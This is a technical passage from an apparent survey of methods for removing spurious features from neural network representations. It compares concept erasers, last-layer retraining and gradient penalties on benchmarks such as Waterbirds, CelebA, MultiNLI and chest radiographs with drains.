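
The losses in the previous section came from the association between tubes and collapsed lungs in the data. Even if the label and artifact are independent, a correction can also damage the core feature because of how the network stores the two features. A layer with 768 coordinates has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a network may represent more features than that. If the direction for the tube isn't perpendicular to the direction for the collapsed lung, deleting the first removes part of the second.

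### The angle between two directions

Suppose the core feature moves the representation along a unit vector u and the artifact moves it along a unit vector v:

h = Yu + Zv + noise.

The label Y and the artifact Z are independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise is standard normal in every direction. Let θ be the angle between u and v. Projecting out v turns u into

u − (u·v)v, which has length sin θ.

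The noise in the remaining direction stays the same size, so in a two-dimensional layer the best classifier is right with probability Φ(sin θ). Deleting only the part of v perpendicular to u would instead leave the core feature intact, but a share cos θ of the artifact's signal would remain, now exactly along u.

| Angle θ | Core signal left after projecting out v | Accuracy | Artifact signal left if the core is spared |
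|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.00 | 84.1% | 0 |
| 75° | 0.97 | 83.3% | 0.26 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 80.7% | 0.50 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 76.0% | 0.71 |
| 30° | 0.50 | 69.1% | 0.87 |

LEACE deletes the same direction here, so a retrained head reaches the same accuracy.

Stopping a linear head from using the artifact doesn't avoid the loss either. For the score to stay the same when the artifact changes, the head's weights must be perpendicular to v, which leaves only a fraction sin θ of the core signal. The table probably overstates the loss, because real layers have many more dimensions and the core feature may have other directions that overlap less with the artifact.

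### How a probe can mix separate features

An eraser can also damage the core feature when the network stores it separately from the artifact. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) trace this damage to the probe that many erasers use to locate the artifact. Unlike the geometric damage above, it occurs only if the core feature and the artifact are associated, but an association in a few examples is enough.

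Their lemma assumes conditions that favour the probe. The artifact and core features occupy separate blocks of coordinates, and a linear probe can classify every training example correctly from the artifact block alone. A probe's margin is the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples. Suppose the core features also happen to separate, by artifact value, the examples nearest the boundary of the largest-margin probe that reads only the artifact block. The largest-margin probe on the whole representation then gives the core features some weight, which widens the margin without making the probe more accurate. Under mild conditions, logistic regression on separable data approaches this largest-margin solution if trained long enough.

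For example, suppose a dataset contains four kinds of image, with representations (c, a) equal to (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 3) and (1, −3). The sign of a always identifies the artifact. A probe that reads only a has a margin of 1, set by the first two kinds, for which c and a have the same sign. The largest-margin probe gives c and a equal weight, which raises the margin to √2.

INLP then projects out this slanted direction and returns ((c − a)/2, (a − c)/2). The first two kinds of image both end up at (0, 0), so the representation no longer distinguishes them by core feature or by artifact. A head that uses only the first coordinate didn't depend on the artifact before the projection, but afterwards it computes (c − a)/2, which varies with the artifact.

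Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds of INLP cannot undo this mixing. For adversarial removal, they consider a linear layer trained on a frozen encoder. Under similar assumptions, some layer that keeps part of the artifact gives the adversary the same accuracy as the ideal layer but gives the task classifier a wider margin. The adversary's accuracy therefore can't show which of the two layers training has found.

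### Tests on classifiers that ignored the artifact

To test INLP, Kumar and colleagues started with "clean" classifiers, trained only on examples with a single artifact value so that they had no reason to use the artifact. A good eraser should leave the accuracy of such a classifier unchanged. The experiments covered three real tasks:

- MultiNLI, where the classifier predicts whether one sentence contradicts another and the artifact is a negation word such as "never".
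- Tweets in which the classifier predicts whether the writer mentions another user, with gender as the artifact.
- Tweets in which the classifier predicts sentiment, with race as the artifact.

The data used to fit INLP varied in how often the label and artifact agreed. On MultiNLI, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of association except zero. On the tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. The classifier heads stayed frozen, which makes such a collapse easier. INLP barely reduced profession accuracy in the fine-tuned BERT described earlier, where the last layer could adapt.

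Stopping INLP early can leave a classifier that uses the artifact more than it did at the start. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the artifact was sentence length. When the label and the artifact agreed in 80% of examples, task accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. At that point, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the first projection. These results are a further reason to doubt amnesic probing with INLP.

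For real data, where one can't easily edit the artifact, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score:

ψ = |1 − A/A*|.

A is the classifier's accuracy on the examples that break the association, such as waterbirds on land, and A* is a clean classifier's accuracy on the same examples. If the clean classifier gets 90% and the tested one gets 72%, the score is 0.2. On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the score compared with ordinary training but left it well above zero. On both sets of tweets, it made no significant difference, and it raised the score of a classifier that had been clean.

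### Estimating both directions together

If the trouble is that a probe for the artifact borrows core features, one remedy is to estimate the core features at the same time. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, do this with a method that predates SPLINCE and shares two of its authors. Joint subspace estimation (JSE) fits two logistic regressions at once, one for the label and one for the artifact, and requires their weight vectors to be perpendicular. It then works in two nested loops:

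1. Fit both regressions, set aside the task direction by projecting it out, and fit again. Repeat until no further task direction passes a statistical test.
2. Take the artifact direction from the last fit and delete it from the representation.
3. Return to the first step, and stop when no further artifact direction passes the test.

A direction counts as an artifact direction only if it predicts the artifact better than a constant guess does and better than it predicts the label. INLP checks only the first condition, so it can delete a direction that mostly carries the core feature.

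Holstege and colleagues compared the methods on the last layer of fine-tuned networks, training a new linear head after each removal. The artifact was the background in Waterbirds, sex in CelebA (with blond hair as the label), and two exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence in MultiNLI. Label and artifact agreed in 90% of the training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on balanced test data, averaged over five runs.

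| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| INLP | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| R-LACE | 57.4% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| JSE | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |

On Waterbirds, JSE did as well as training on balanced data, where every method reached 87% to 88%. LEACE did worst on landbirds on land (61.1%) and much better on landbirds on water (91.1%). As in the reversal described in the previous section, the land background counted against the landbird label it usually accompanies.

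The spuriousness score would not show that reversal, because it leaves out the groups that follow the association. With the classifier trained on balanced data as the clean one, the score at 90% agreement falls from about 0.15 without removal to 0.03 after LEACE.

Most of the damage in the table probably comes from the association between label and artifact in the data, rather than from overlapping directions. When label and artifact agreed only half the time, the linear erasers stayed within about 1.3 points of the uncorrected model on all three datasets. So deleting the artifact's direction did little damage in these networks once the data were balanced and the head could adapt.

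In artificial data where Holstege and colleagues placed the core feature's direction 75° from the artifact's, erasers other than JSE lost accuracy even when the two features were uncorrelated. JSE lost less, but because it always returns perpendicular directions, it removed a small part of the core feature and left a small part of the artifact. It also did not separate the two directions reliably when samples were small and the features were strongly associated. INLP got worse with more data, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect that the core feature predicts the artifact.

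JSE leads except on MultiNLI. After JSE at 90% agreement, the classifier was 94% accurate on non-contradictions without exclamation marks but only 63% accurate on contradictions without them, so some of the shortcut remained. LEACE overcorrected and did worst on the groups that followed the association. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes the two features overlap in BERT's summary of the sentence pair. Even so, when they applied the methods to a clean BERT, every method except JSE reduced accuracy.

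### P-ClArC

Researchers who work on image artifacts such as watermarks often represent the artifact by a single concept direction and leave the rest of the network alone. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced a method of this kind called projective class artifact compensation, or P-ClArC. With v the unit vector for the artifact and m the average representation of images without it, P-ClArC replaces h by

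h′ = h − v(v·(h − m)).

After the correction, every image has the same position along v, which is the average position of clean images. The method requires no retraining. If the next layer is a linear head with weights w, its output on the corrected representation, w·h′, equals (w − (w·v)v)·h plus a constant, so an engineer can get the same predictions by editing the head instead. Editing the head leaves the artifact in the representation and only stops the model from using it.

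P-ClArC assumes that all other features lie in directions perpendicular to v. Clean images would then barely vary along v, and the projection would hardly change them.

Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC on an ImageNet classifier that associated mannequin heads with the class "stole", a kind of shawl. When they added the artifact direction to the activations of every test image, the average normalised score of the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48. P-ClArC brought it back to 0.87. The projection therefore cancels the vector that the researchers had added, but this is weak evidence about real mannequin heads, because they used the same vector to add the artifact and to remove it. Adding colour to handwritten digits is a fairer test, because it changes the images themselves. The corrected networks were more accurate than the originals on coloured digits, though they remained somewhat sensitive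 to the colour.

### Correcting only the images that need it

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption that an artifact's direction is perpendicular to the directions of legitimate features and found that it fails. In a network trained on photographs of skin lesions (ISIC2019), clean images with pale skin or white patches had high values along the direction for light reflections. Those features may matter for the diagnosis, and P-ClArC suppresses them in every image.

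Bareeva and colleagues also compared estimated artifact directions with the change in activations caused by pasting the artifact into an image. For reflections, the weights of a linear classifier had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 with the actual change, and a direction fitted to reproduce the activations had 0.62. For a green box pasted into drawings of birds, the classifier's weights had 0.10 and the fitted direction 0.82. A classifier's weights can therefore be almost at a right angle to the change that the artifact causes, even when the classifier detects the artifact well. Bareeva and colleagues used the fitted directions in their corrections.

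Reactive correction runs the network once, checks a condition, and applies P-ClArC only if it holds. The condition can be that a separate classifier detects the artifact, that the network has predicted a class associated with the artifact, or both. Images that don't meet the condition keep their original representation.

In an experiment on bird images, Bareeva and colleagues added a green box to a third of the training images of one species and changed their labels to the other species. A ResNet18 network trained on these data classified 98.8% of clean images correctly, but only 12.1% of images with the box. P-ClArC, which projects out the box direction for every image, raised accuracy on images with the box to 100% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 40.1%. A model that assigned every image to the first species would get the same scores, so the 100% isn't evidence of a successful correction.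 The box direction overlapped with the features of the second species, so removing it made the network misclassify those birds. Reactive P-ClArC, which applies the projection only where a classifier detects the box, achieved 97.6% on clean images and 97.0% on images with the box. In two other networks, however, the reactive versions preserved clean accuracy but didn't repair the classification of images with the box.

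For the skin lesions, each cell below shows accuracy on clean test images, then on attacked images. The researchers added a reflection to every attacked image.

| Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC on every image | Only where an artifact is detected | Only where an associated class is predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3% / 50.1% | 61.0% / 45.1% | 83.0% / 46.2% | 83.3% / 59.5% |
| VGG16 | 79.5% / 20.1% | 63.8% / 56.8% | 79.2% / 27.6% | 78.2% / 47.7% |
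| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% / 57.9% | 51.5% / 51.7% | 83.5% / 59.8% | 78.6% / 65.7% |

Reactive correction clearly protects clean images. The results on attacked images are less convincing, particularly when the correction depends on detecting the artifact. In VGG16, applying P-ClArC to every image raised accuracy on attacked images by 37 points, while applying it only when a detector found the artifact raised it by 7. Every attacked image contains a reflection, so the detector probably missed many of them. A better detector might not help ResNet18, where applying the projection to every attacked image lowered accuracy below that of the uncorrected model. Images that contain the artifact still lose any core signal that lies along v.

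Reactive correction also doesn't erase the artifact. All corrected images have exactly the same position along the deleted direction, while other images' positions vary, so a nonlinear probe could easily pick out the images that met the condition.

### Making the concept directions perpendicular

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, try to find a better direction to remove. When two features often occur together, an estimate of one direction tends to include part of the other. In CelebA, for example, adding the estimated direction for "necktie" to an image generator's internal code also gave people moustaches. Erogullari and colleagues therefore estimate many concept directions jointly and minimise

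L + α‖CCᵀ − I‖².

L measures how well the directions account for the activations, each row of C is one concept direction, and I is the identity matrix. Since CCᵀ contains the cosine similarities between the directions, the second term penalises every pair that isn't perpendicular. A moderate α made the directions almost perfectly perpendicular, and they still detected their concepts almost as well. A very large α produced perpendicular directions that no longer corresponded to the concepts.

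To test the effect on shortcuts, they trained a VGG16 network to recognise blond hair in CelebA after adding a timestamp to 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and 10% of the rest, to entangle the two artifacts. The uncorrected network did well on clean images and poorly on attacked images, which all had a timestamp. P-ClArC with the ordinary timestamp direction slightly improved accuracy on attacked images but sharply reduced it on clean ones. With the perpendicular direction, the network did well on both.

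This result is encouraging, but it comes from one planted artifact in one network. The joint estimate included the 40 original CelebA attributes, and one of them, blond hair, was the label. The method therefore pushed the timestamp direction away from the label's direction, much as JSE would. Researchers would need labels for every feature they want to protect.

The penalty also changes only the estimated directions, not the network. If an ordinary estimate is wrong because timestamps and boxes occur together, a perpendicular estimate can correct it. But if the network itself represents the artifact and the core feature 45° apart, deleting a direction perpendicular to the core feature leaves 71% of the artifact's signal in place.

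### When one unit carries both features

Suppose a unit in a chest radiograph classifier responds to thin pale lines. Both the edge of a collapsed lung and the wall of a tube could activate it. Its output is c + a, where c is 1 if a lung edge is visible and a is 1 if there is a tube. An output of 1 could mean an untreated pneumothorax or a drained lung that has fully re-expanded. Setting the unit to zero erases both features, and giving it zero weight in the head stops the model from using either. If no other unit helps to distinguish a lung edge from a tube, erasure and use removal harm the diagnosis equally.

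The features may still be separate at an earlier layer. Anders and colleagues found this in ImageNet, where some images of stoles had rounded corners. At an early layer, P-ClArC reduced the influence of the corners, as intended. At a later layer, it mainly reduced the influence of the stole, and the corners became more important. Every image with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the examples didn't determine which feature the direction should represent. Images in which the two features occur separately would resolve this at any layer.

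If the data separate the features but the network doesn't, one could switch to another encoder, since Akbari and colleagues found that erasure reduced accuracy less in some larger models. Alternatively, one could retrain the network to detect the lung edge without the tube, for instance by penalizing how strongly its output responds to the artifact.

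## Removing use while the information stays

The least intrusive way to stop a model from using a spurious feature is to replace only its head and leave the representation unchanged. This works only if the network has learned the core feature well enough for a new head to rely on it.

### Retraining the last layer

Networks that rely on a spurious feature have often learned the relevant features too, as Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained an image network on Waterbirds and tested it on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary images and 93.7% on the grey ones. When the background matched the bird in every training image, worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4% on ordinary images, but the network still reached 94% on grey ones.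 A network trained only on grey images did barely better, at 95.5%. The network had therefore learned what the birds look like despite the shortcut, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

Their correction, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on the full training set.
2. Discard the head and compute representations for a small set of images in which all groups are equally common.
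3. Fit a new head to these representations by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero.

For the second step, Kirichenko and colleagues kept all the validation images in the smallest group and randomly drew the same number from each other group. They made ten such draws, trained a head on each, and averaged the heads.

The earlier example h = (c, a) shows why balanced data help. When the artifact agreed with the label in 90% of cases, the best head gave it a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. In balanced data, where the artifact agrees with the label in 50% of cases, its weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and the weight on the core feature is still 2.

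The table gives worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks. In CivilComments, the model judges whether an online comment is toxic, and the artifact is a mention of a demographic group.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| New head on balanced data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

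On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. A drop is expected because this average weights each group by how common it is in training, and using the background helps on that measure.

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in the paper that introduced Waterbirds, trains the whole network instead. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, but Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst-performing group by giving that group more weight during training. It needs an artifact label for every training image and several full training runs to tune, whereas fitting a new head takes minutes and needs those labels only for the small balanced set. Group DRO's objective depends only on predictions, so it doesn't require the network to remove the background from its representation. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite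 follow-up work in which features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from Group DRO, which suggests that much of Group DRO's benefit comes from changes to the head.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied why retraining the last layer reduces a network's use of a spurious feature. They trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s, with the core and spurious features computed from separate parts of the string. The networks formed two largely separate groups of units, one for each feature, and retraining the last layer mostly reduced the weights on the spurious group. The spurious units remained after the network had learned the core feature. When the two features agreed in 90% of examples, the spurious feature stayed decodable even after long training, but at about 60% agreement it gradually faded.

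Qiu and colleagues fitted a separate head to each feature in image networks and found that few units had large weights in both heads. This is encouraging, but the separation was built into the synthetic data. The skin-lesion network in the previous section also shows that legitimate features can share a direction with an artifact.

### When a new head is not enough

A very strong association can keep the network from learning the core feature at all. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label in a fraction q of examples, and the network already predicts the label from it with confidence q. The remaining error is 1 − q on examples where the two agree and q where they disagree, which averages 2q(1 − q). With no association, the average would be ½, so the association shrinks the training signal for the core feature to a fraction 4q(1 − q). This fraction is 0.19 at 95% agreement and zero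 at 100%.

Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network on images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car, truck, cat or dog, labelled by the photograph's class. One digit appeared only with cars and cats, and the other only with trucks and dogs. The network could therefore classify every training image by reading the digit and telling vehicles from animals, without learning to tell cars from trucks or cats from dogs. On test images with random pairings, its accuracy was 49.24%. Fitting a new head to such pairings raised this to 68.12%, compared with 87.75% for a network trained on the photographs alone. Yet the original network told vehicles from animals with 96.83% accuracy. It had learned the part of the core feature that the digit didn't supply, but its representation seems to have lacked much of the rest.

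Du acknowledges that these images are artificial, and the network trained on perfectly confounded Waterbirds data did much better. That network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which probably gave it useful features for birds before it saw the confounded images. A perfect association is likely to do the most harm when the network can learn the core feature only from the confounded data.

Retraining can also fail when the core feature predicts the recorded label less reliably than the artifact does. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed a two-layer linear network in which both features predict the label with some noise. The best predictor on the training data gives the core feature a share

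η_a² / (η_c² + η_a²)

of the weight, where η_c² and η_a² are the noise variances of the core feature and the artifact. With equal noise the share is one half. If the core feature's noise variance is four times the artifact's, it is one fifth. The network then learns a mixture in which the core feature is faint, and a new head that amplifies the mixture to recover the core also amplifies the artifact.

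Ye and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by flipping labels until 10% of them no longer matched the bird, while the background disagreed with the label in 5% of training images. With this noise, worst-group accuracy after retraining the head fell from 95.0% to 87.6%. (They took the worse of two groups defined by background, so these figures aren't comparable with the four-group ones above.) Training on the noisy labels had made the representation worse. The labels used to fit the new head were also noisy, but that doesn't explain the drop, because a head fitted in the same way to features from the pretrained network, with no supervised training on Waterbirds, scored 93.2% without noise and 93.1% with it. Their remedy, which freezes some of the pretrained features, chosen without labels, and trains the rest, reached 92.4% at the highest noise level.

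In CANDID-PTX, the presence or absence of a tube doesn't match the diagnosis in about 11% of images. By this account, a new head is at risk there only if the visible lung fails to match the recorded diagnosis about as often. Expert outlines make that unlikely, though a dataset with many subtle cases and less careful labels could plausibly have a mismatch rate that high.

Retraining only the head works only partly when the artifact pervades the network. On images whose shape and texture suggest different objects, a standard ImageNet network follows the shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the head on images with altered textures. A full network trained on those images reaches 81.4%.

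### Penalising the response to an artifact

A new head learns to ignore the tube only from examples that break the association. If there are none, engineers can penalise the model directly for responding to the tube. Let s(h) be the score that the head computes and v a unit vector for the artifact. The gradient penalty gives the training loss

task loss + λ · average of (∇s(h)·v)².

The slope ∇s(h)·v measures how fast the score changes as the representation moves along v, the artifact's direction. For a linear head, the slope is w·v, the same for every image. In the example h = (c, a) with a weight of 2 on the tube, the penalty adds 4λ to the loss, and training can reduce the penalty by shrinking that weight. In a head with several layers, the slope differs between images, so the penalty averages over them.

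Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) introduced an early version of this method, RR-ClArC, in *From Hope to Safety* as a successor to the projection method P-ClArC. They estimate v at one layer, freeze that layer and all earlier ones so that v stays valid, and fine-tune the later layers with the penalty.

As with erasers, the direction of the best probe is usually the wrong choice for v. In the earlier layer h = (c, c + a), the best probe has direction (−1, 1). A head with zero slope along that direction has equal weights, so it computes a multiple of 2c + a, which still depends on the artifact. Changing a moves h along (0, 1), so a head with zero slope along (0, 1) depends only on c.

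Dreyer and colleagues find the artifact's direction from the covariance between the activations and the artifact label. For a binary artifact, this direction points along the difference between the group averages. They compared it with the change in activations when they added the artifact to images. In one network, the covariance direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change, while directions from support vector machines and other regression methods stayed below 0.6.

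The next table compares corrections to that network, a VGG16. The artifacts were extra brightness in hand X-rays used to estimate age, a message hidden in the pixel values of skin-lesion photographs, a timestamp on ImageNet pictures of one kind of fish, and collars in CelebA, where people with collars are rarely blond. Each cell gives accuracy on clean test images, then on images with the artifact. A-ClArC fine-tunes the later layers while adding the artifact direction to every image's activations, so that the direction no longer helps predict the label.

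| Method | Bone age | Skin lesions | ImageNet | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 78.8% / 49.8% | 76.2% / 34.9% | 68.7% / 43.5% | 93.7% / 82.8% |
| P-ClArC | 78.9% / 77.4% | 75.1% / 49.0% | 68.3% / 62.6% | 56.6% / 60.8% |
| A-ClArC | 77.8% / 69.0% | 75.2% / 49.5% | 67.7% / 60.9% | 93.0% / 90.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 78.8% / 77.7% | 74.3% / 57.0% | 68.5% / 62.6% | 93.6% / 92.6% |

Across three networks and four datasets, the gradient penalty had the highest accuracy on images with the artifact, with one tie. Its advantage over projection was largest where projection damaged accuracy on clean images. For skin lesions in EfficientNet-B0, projection (P-ClArC) cut clean accuracy from 84.2% to 19.7%, while the gradient penalty cut it to 78.7%. Some loss is expected if the artifact's direction overlaps with useful features.

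The penalty also doesn't completely stop the model from using the artifact. In a ResNet-18 trained on the skin lesions, the score still rose along the artifact direction for 76% of the images that contained the artifact. If only random effects remained, this figure would be about 50%.

A penalty, unlike an eraser, can apply to some outputs and not others. Dreyer and colleagues stopped the fish class from using timestamps without reducing accuracy on related classes such as "digital clock". Both P-ClArC and A-ClArC reduced accuracy on those classes. Fel and colleagues made the penalty depend on the content of the image. They trained one head to recognise golf balls by the tee when a tee is visible and by the ball otherwise. Hiding the tee lowered that head's score by about 27%, and hiding the ball in the same images lowered it by about 7%.

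### Waterbirds without counterexamples

Fel and colleagues tested penalties on the version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in all 2,066 training images. Nothing in this data favors using the bird over the background when fitting a new head. The only extra information was 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, without labels for the type of bird. They computed the background direction v as the average difference between the two versions.

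They compared seven penalties, three of which show the main differences. The last column gives the value for a linear head with weight w₂ on the artifact coordinate a, where a′ is the coordinate of another image.

| Penalty | Quantity that it squares | Linear head |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the score along v | w₂² |
| Gradient × input | Slope times the image's position along v | w₂²a² |
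| Shuffling | Change in the score after swapping in another image's position along v | w₂²(a′ − a)² |

With the DINOv2 encoder frozen, all seven penalties brought worst-group accuracy above 95% for a linear head and above 94% for a three-layer head. Projection, LEACE and INLP did about as well. A frozen encoder can't change in response to the correction, so deleting the background direction and stopping the head from using it give similar accuracy.

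When training could change the whole network, ordinary training reached 51.6% accuracy in the worst group. Adding penalties at the last layer raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. With penalties at the encoder's ninth block, accuracy ranged from 85.9% for gradient × input to 93.8% for shuffling, which was better than with projection, LEACE and INLP. At that depth, these erasers had left the nonlinear trace described earlier.

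The choice of direction again mattered more than the form of the penalty. In a further test on the frozen encoder with gradient × input, worst-group accuracy was about 90% using the difference between averages and about 80% using the direction of a logistic probe fitted to the same images. It was only 61% to 63% using the direction of the best least-squares probe.

These results show that a model can learn to ignore an artifact that predicts its training labels perfectly. But they depend on having images of the same bird on two backgrounds, which make the artifact's direction unusually easy to estimate. Hospitals don't have equivalent pairs of images showing the same patient at the same moment with and without a tube.

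For chest drains, Fel and colleagues trained a linear head on frozen RAD-DINO representations of ordinary radiographs from 1,152 CheXpert patients, half with both a pneumothorax and a drain and half with neither. They estimated the drain direction from 600 other radiographs, balanced by diagnosis and drain. Ordinary training reached 33.3% in the worst group, and training on balanced data reached 56.0%. Penalties and erasers both closed most of that gap.

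They also tried to find the shortcut without drain labels. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each representation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, supplied candidate features. A language model then used the image regions where each feature was active to classify whether it marked a spurious cue, such as a tube. With eight directions derived from these classifications, several penalties matched or exceeded the balanced reference.

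The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so a worst-group accuracy near 56% has a standard error of about 10 points, and small differences between methods could easily be noise. The reference is barely better than chance. Removing the shortcut didn't make these heads good at detecting pneumothorax in the hardest group. Anyone with 600 radiographs balanced by diagnosis and drain could simply retrain the head on them.

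### Why some penalties erase the artifact

Some of these penalties can also remove the information. The gradient × input penalty for a linear head, w₂²a², is zero if the head gives the artifact no weight or if the encoder sets a to zero. The shuffling penalty is zero if every image has the same a. If the encoder is trainable, the optimiser can lower either penalty by removing the background from the representation. The plain gradient penalty, w₂², doesn't contain a, so shrinking a doesn't reduce it.

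Fel and colleagues observed both outcomes at the last layer. Under the gradient penalty, the average representations of the four groups moved but stayed apart, and a probe could still detect the background. Under gradient × input, the averages for land and water backgrounds merged within each type of bird, and even a new nonlinear probe could not detect the background. That model had stopped encoding the background at this layer, although its designers had only trained it to stop using the background.

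To confirm the cause, they scaled down the part of the gradient that passes through the image's position along v. With that part switched off, the background stayed as readable as after ordinary training. As they turned it up, the background stayed readable up to a critical value, then abruptly became undetectable to the original probe. Stronger penalties lowered this critical value. An engineer who wants to keep the artifact readable can therefore block this part of the gradient and still penalise the model for using the artifact.

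### How the artifact moves away from a fixed penalty

A trainable encoder can also keep the penalty at zero while the model still uses the artifact. Suppose the layer initially outputs (c, a), and the penalty w₂² drives the head's weight on the second coordinate to zero. If the encoder then adds a small multiple of a to the first coordinate, the layer outputs (c + εa, a) and the score becomes w₁c + w₁εa. The score depends on the artifact again, but the penalty is still zero.

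Re-estimating the direction fixes this. The artifact now moves the representation along (ε, 1), and the head's slope in that direction is w₁ε + w₂, so the penalty is positive again. The head can bring the penalty back to zero by setting w₂ = −εw₁, which subtracts the artifact's contribution to the first coordinate and keeps c.

Fel and colleagues worked out how fast this re-encoding starts in a linear network trained with squared error. They studied a fixed projection, which acts like a very strong penalty. Let β be the weight that the best linear predictor would give the artifact. Just after the projection, the model's error is missing exactly the term βa. The gradient for the encoder's weight from the artifact into the first coordinate is the head's weight w₁ times the average product of error and artifact, so for an artifact with variance 1 the new weight grows at an initial rate of

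w₁β.

Growth therefore begins immediately and is faster for more useful artifacts. It follows the direction the head already uses for core features. Neither the encoder nor the head receives any gradient along the deleted direction, so the old encoding stays where it was.

If the core features can partly stand in for the artifact, the recovery has two phases. Let ρ be the correlation between the artifact and the best matching combination of core features. With the head held fixed, the share of the original reliance that returns by time t is

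1 − ½(e^(−μ(1+ρ)t) + e^(−μ(1−ρ)t)),

where μ sets the speed of learning. For ρ = 0.8, the slow phase is nine times slower than the fast one. At t = 1.37/μ, the model has regained 94% of the performance it lost, measured by squared error, while its reliance on the artifact is back to 58% of the original level. Stopping there gives most of the performance for a little over half of the reliance. When ρ is near zero, stopping early has no such advantage, because only the artifact itself can restore the performance.

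The same drift occurred on Waterbirds. With the penalty fixed on the original direction, worst-group accuracy rose, but the background's actual direction rotated away from the penalised one. When Fel and colleagues re-estimated the direction every 50 training steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With updates every 5,000 steps, the model's reliance on the background grew back between updates, and accuracy dropped temporarily after each update. How often to re-estimate depends on the learning rate and on how much the artifact still helps with the task. Freezing the encoder, as Dreyer and colleagues do, avoids the drift but also prevents the encoder from learning a better core feature.

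### Ablation as a training device

Engineers can also delete the artifact during training to control what the model learns. The deployed model still contains the artifact unless they keep the deletion in place.

SHIFT, which Marks, Rager and colleagues proposed in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), keeps the information. It uses sparse autoencoders to find the features that most affect a classifier's output, and a person inspects them and switches off those that seem irrelevant to the task. Marks and colleagues tried this on the biographies from the earlier sections, with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. Switching off the gender-related features made the classifier much better at recognising professions in balanced data. Retraining the head with those features off brought its performance close to that of a classifier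 trained on balanced data.

The deployed model lacks the selected features, so SHIFT is closer to erasure than to the penalties above. But it does not guarantee erasure, because gender could survive in the part of the representation that the sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct, or in features that the person kept.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, from a 2025 paper by Casademunt and colleagues, projects unwanted concept directions out of a language model's activations during fine-tuning. The finished model runs without the projection, so it still contains the concept. The purpose is to stop fine-tuning from building new behaviour on that concept. One application was to a model that gives harmful answers to general questions after fine-tuning on a narrow task.

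In the two-coordinate example, if training sets a to zero in h = (c, a), the gradient for the weight w₂ is also zero, so w₂ keeps its starting value. When the deletion ends, a head that started with w₂ = 0 still ignores the tube, but one that started with w₂ = 2 uses it as before. So temporary ablation suits a shortcut the model might be about to learn, not one it already has. A trainable encoder can also re-encode the artifact in other directions during fine-tuning, as in the linear analysis above.

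### Whether correction at the last layer comes too late

Most of these methods act near the end of the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, argue that by then a visual cue has spread too far for a late correction to remove its influence. They ran a classifier on pairs of images that differed only in one cue, such as the background. At each layer, they replaced the original image's activations at the cue's location with those from the version without the cue, and measured how much of the cue's effect on the prediction this undid.

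In early layers, the replacement undid most of the effect. In later layers, the difference between the two versions spread to other parts of the image, until replacing the original location changed little. Wang and Lu call this lock-in. On Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a benchmark in which both the scene and an accompanying object are shortcuts, lock-in began at a median of 57% to 66% of the network's depth. The best replacement before lock-in gave a worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than the best one after it.

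Their own correction, Evidence Reset, predicts a suitable layer for each image and reconstructs what the activations there would be without the cue. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.8% on Waterbirds and 77.3% on UrbanCars, compared with 89.8% and 66.2% for retraining the head. They also measured how far each corrected prediction remained from the prediction without the cue, on a scale where 0 means the cue has no remaining influence. On Waterbirds, this distance was 0.14 after Evidence Reset and 0.61 after retraining the head.

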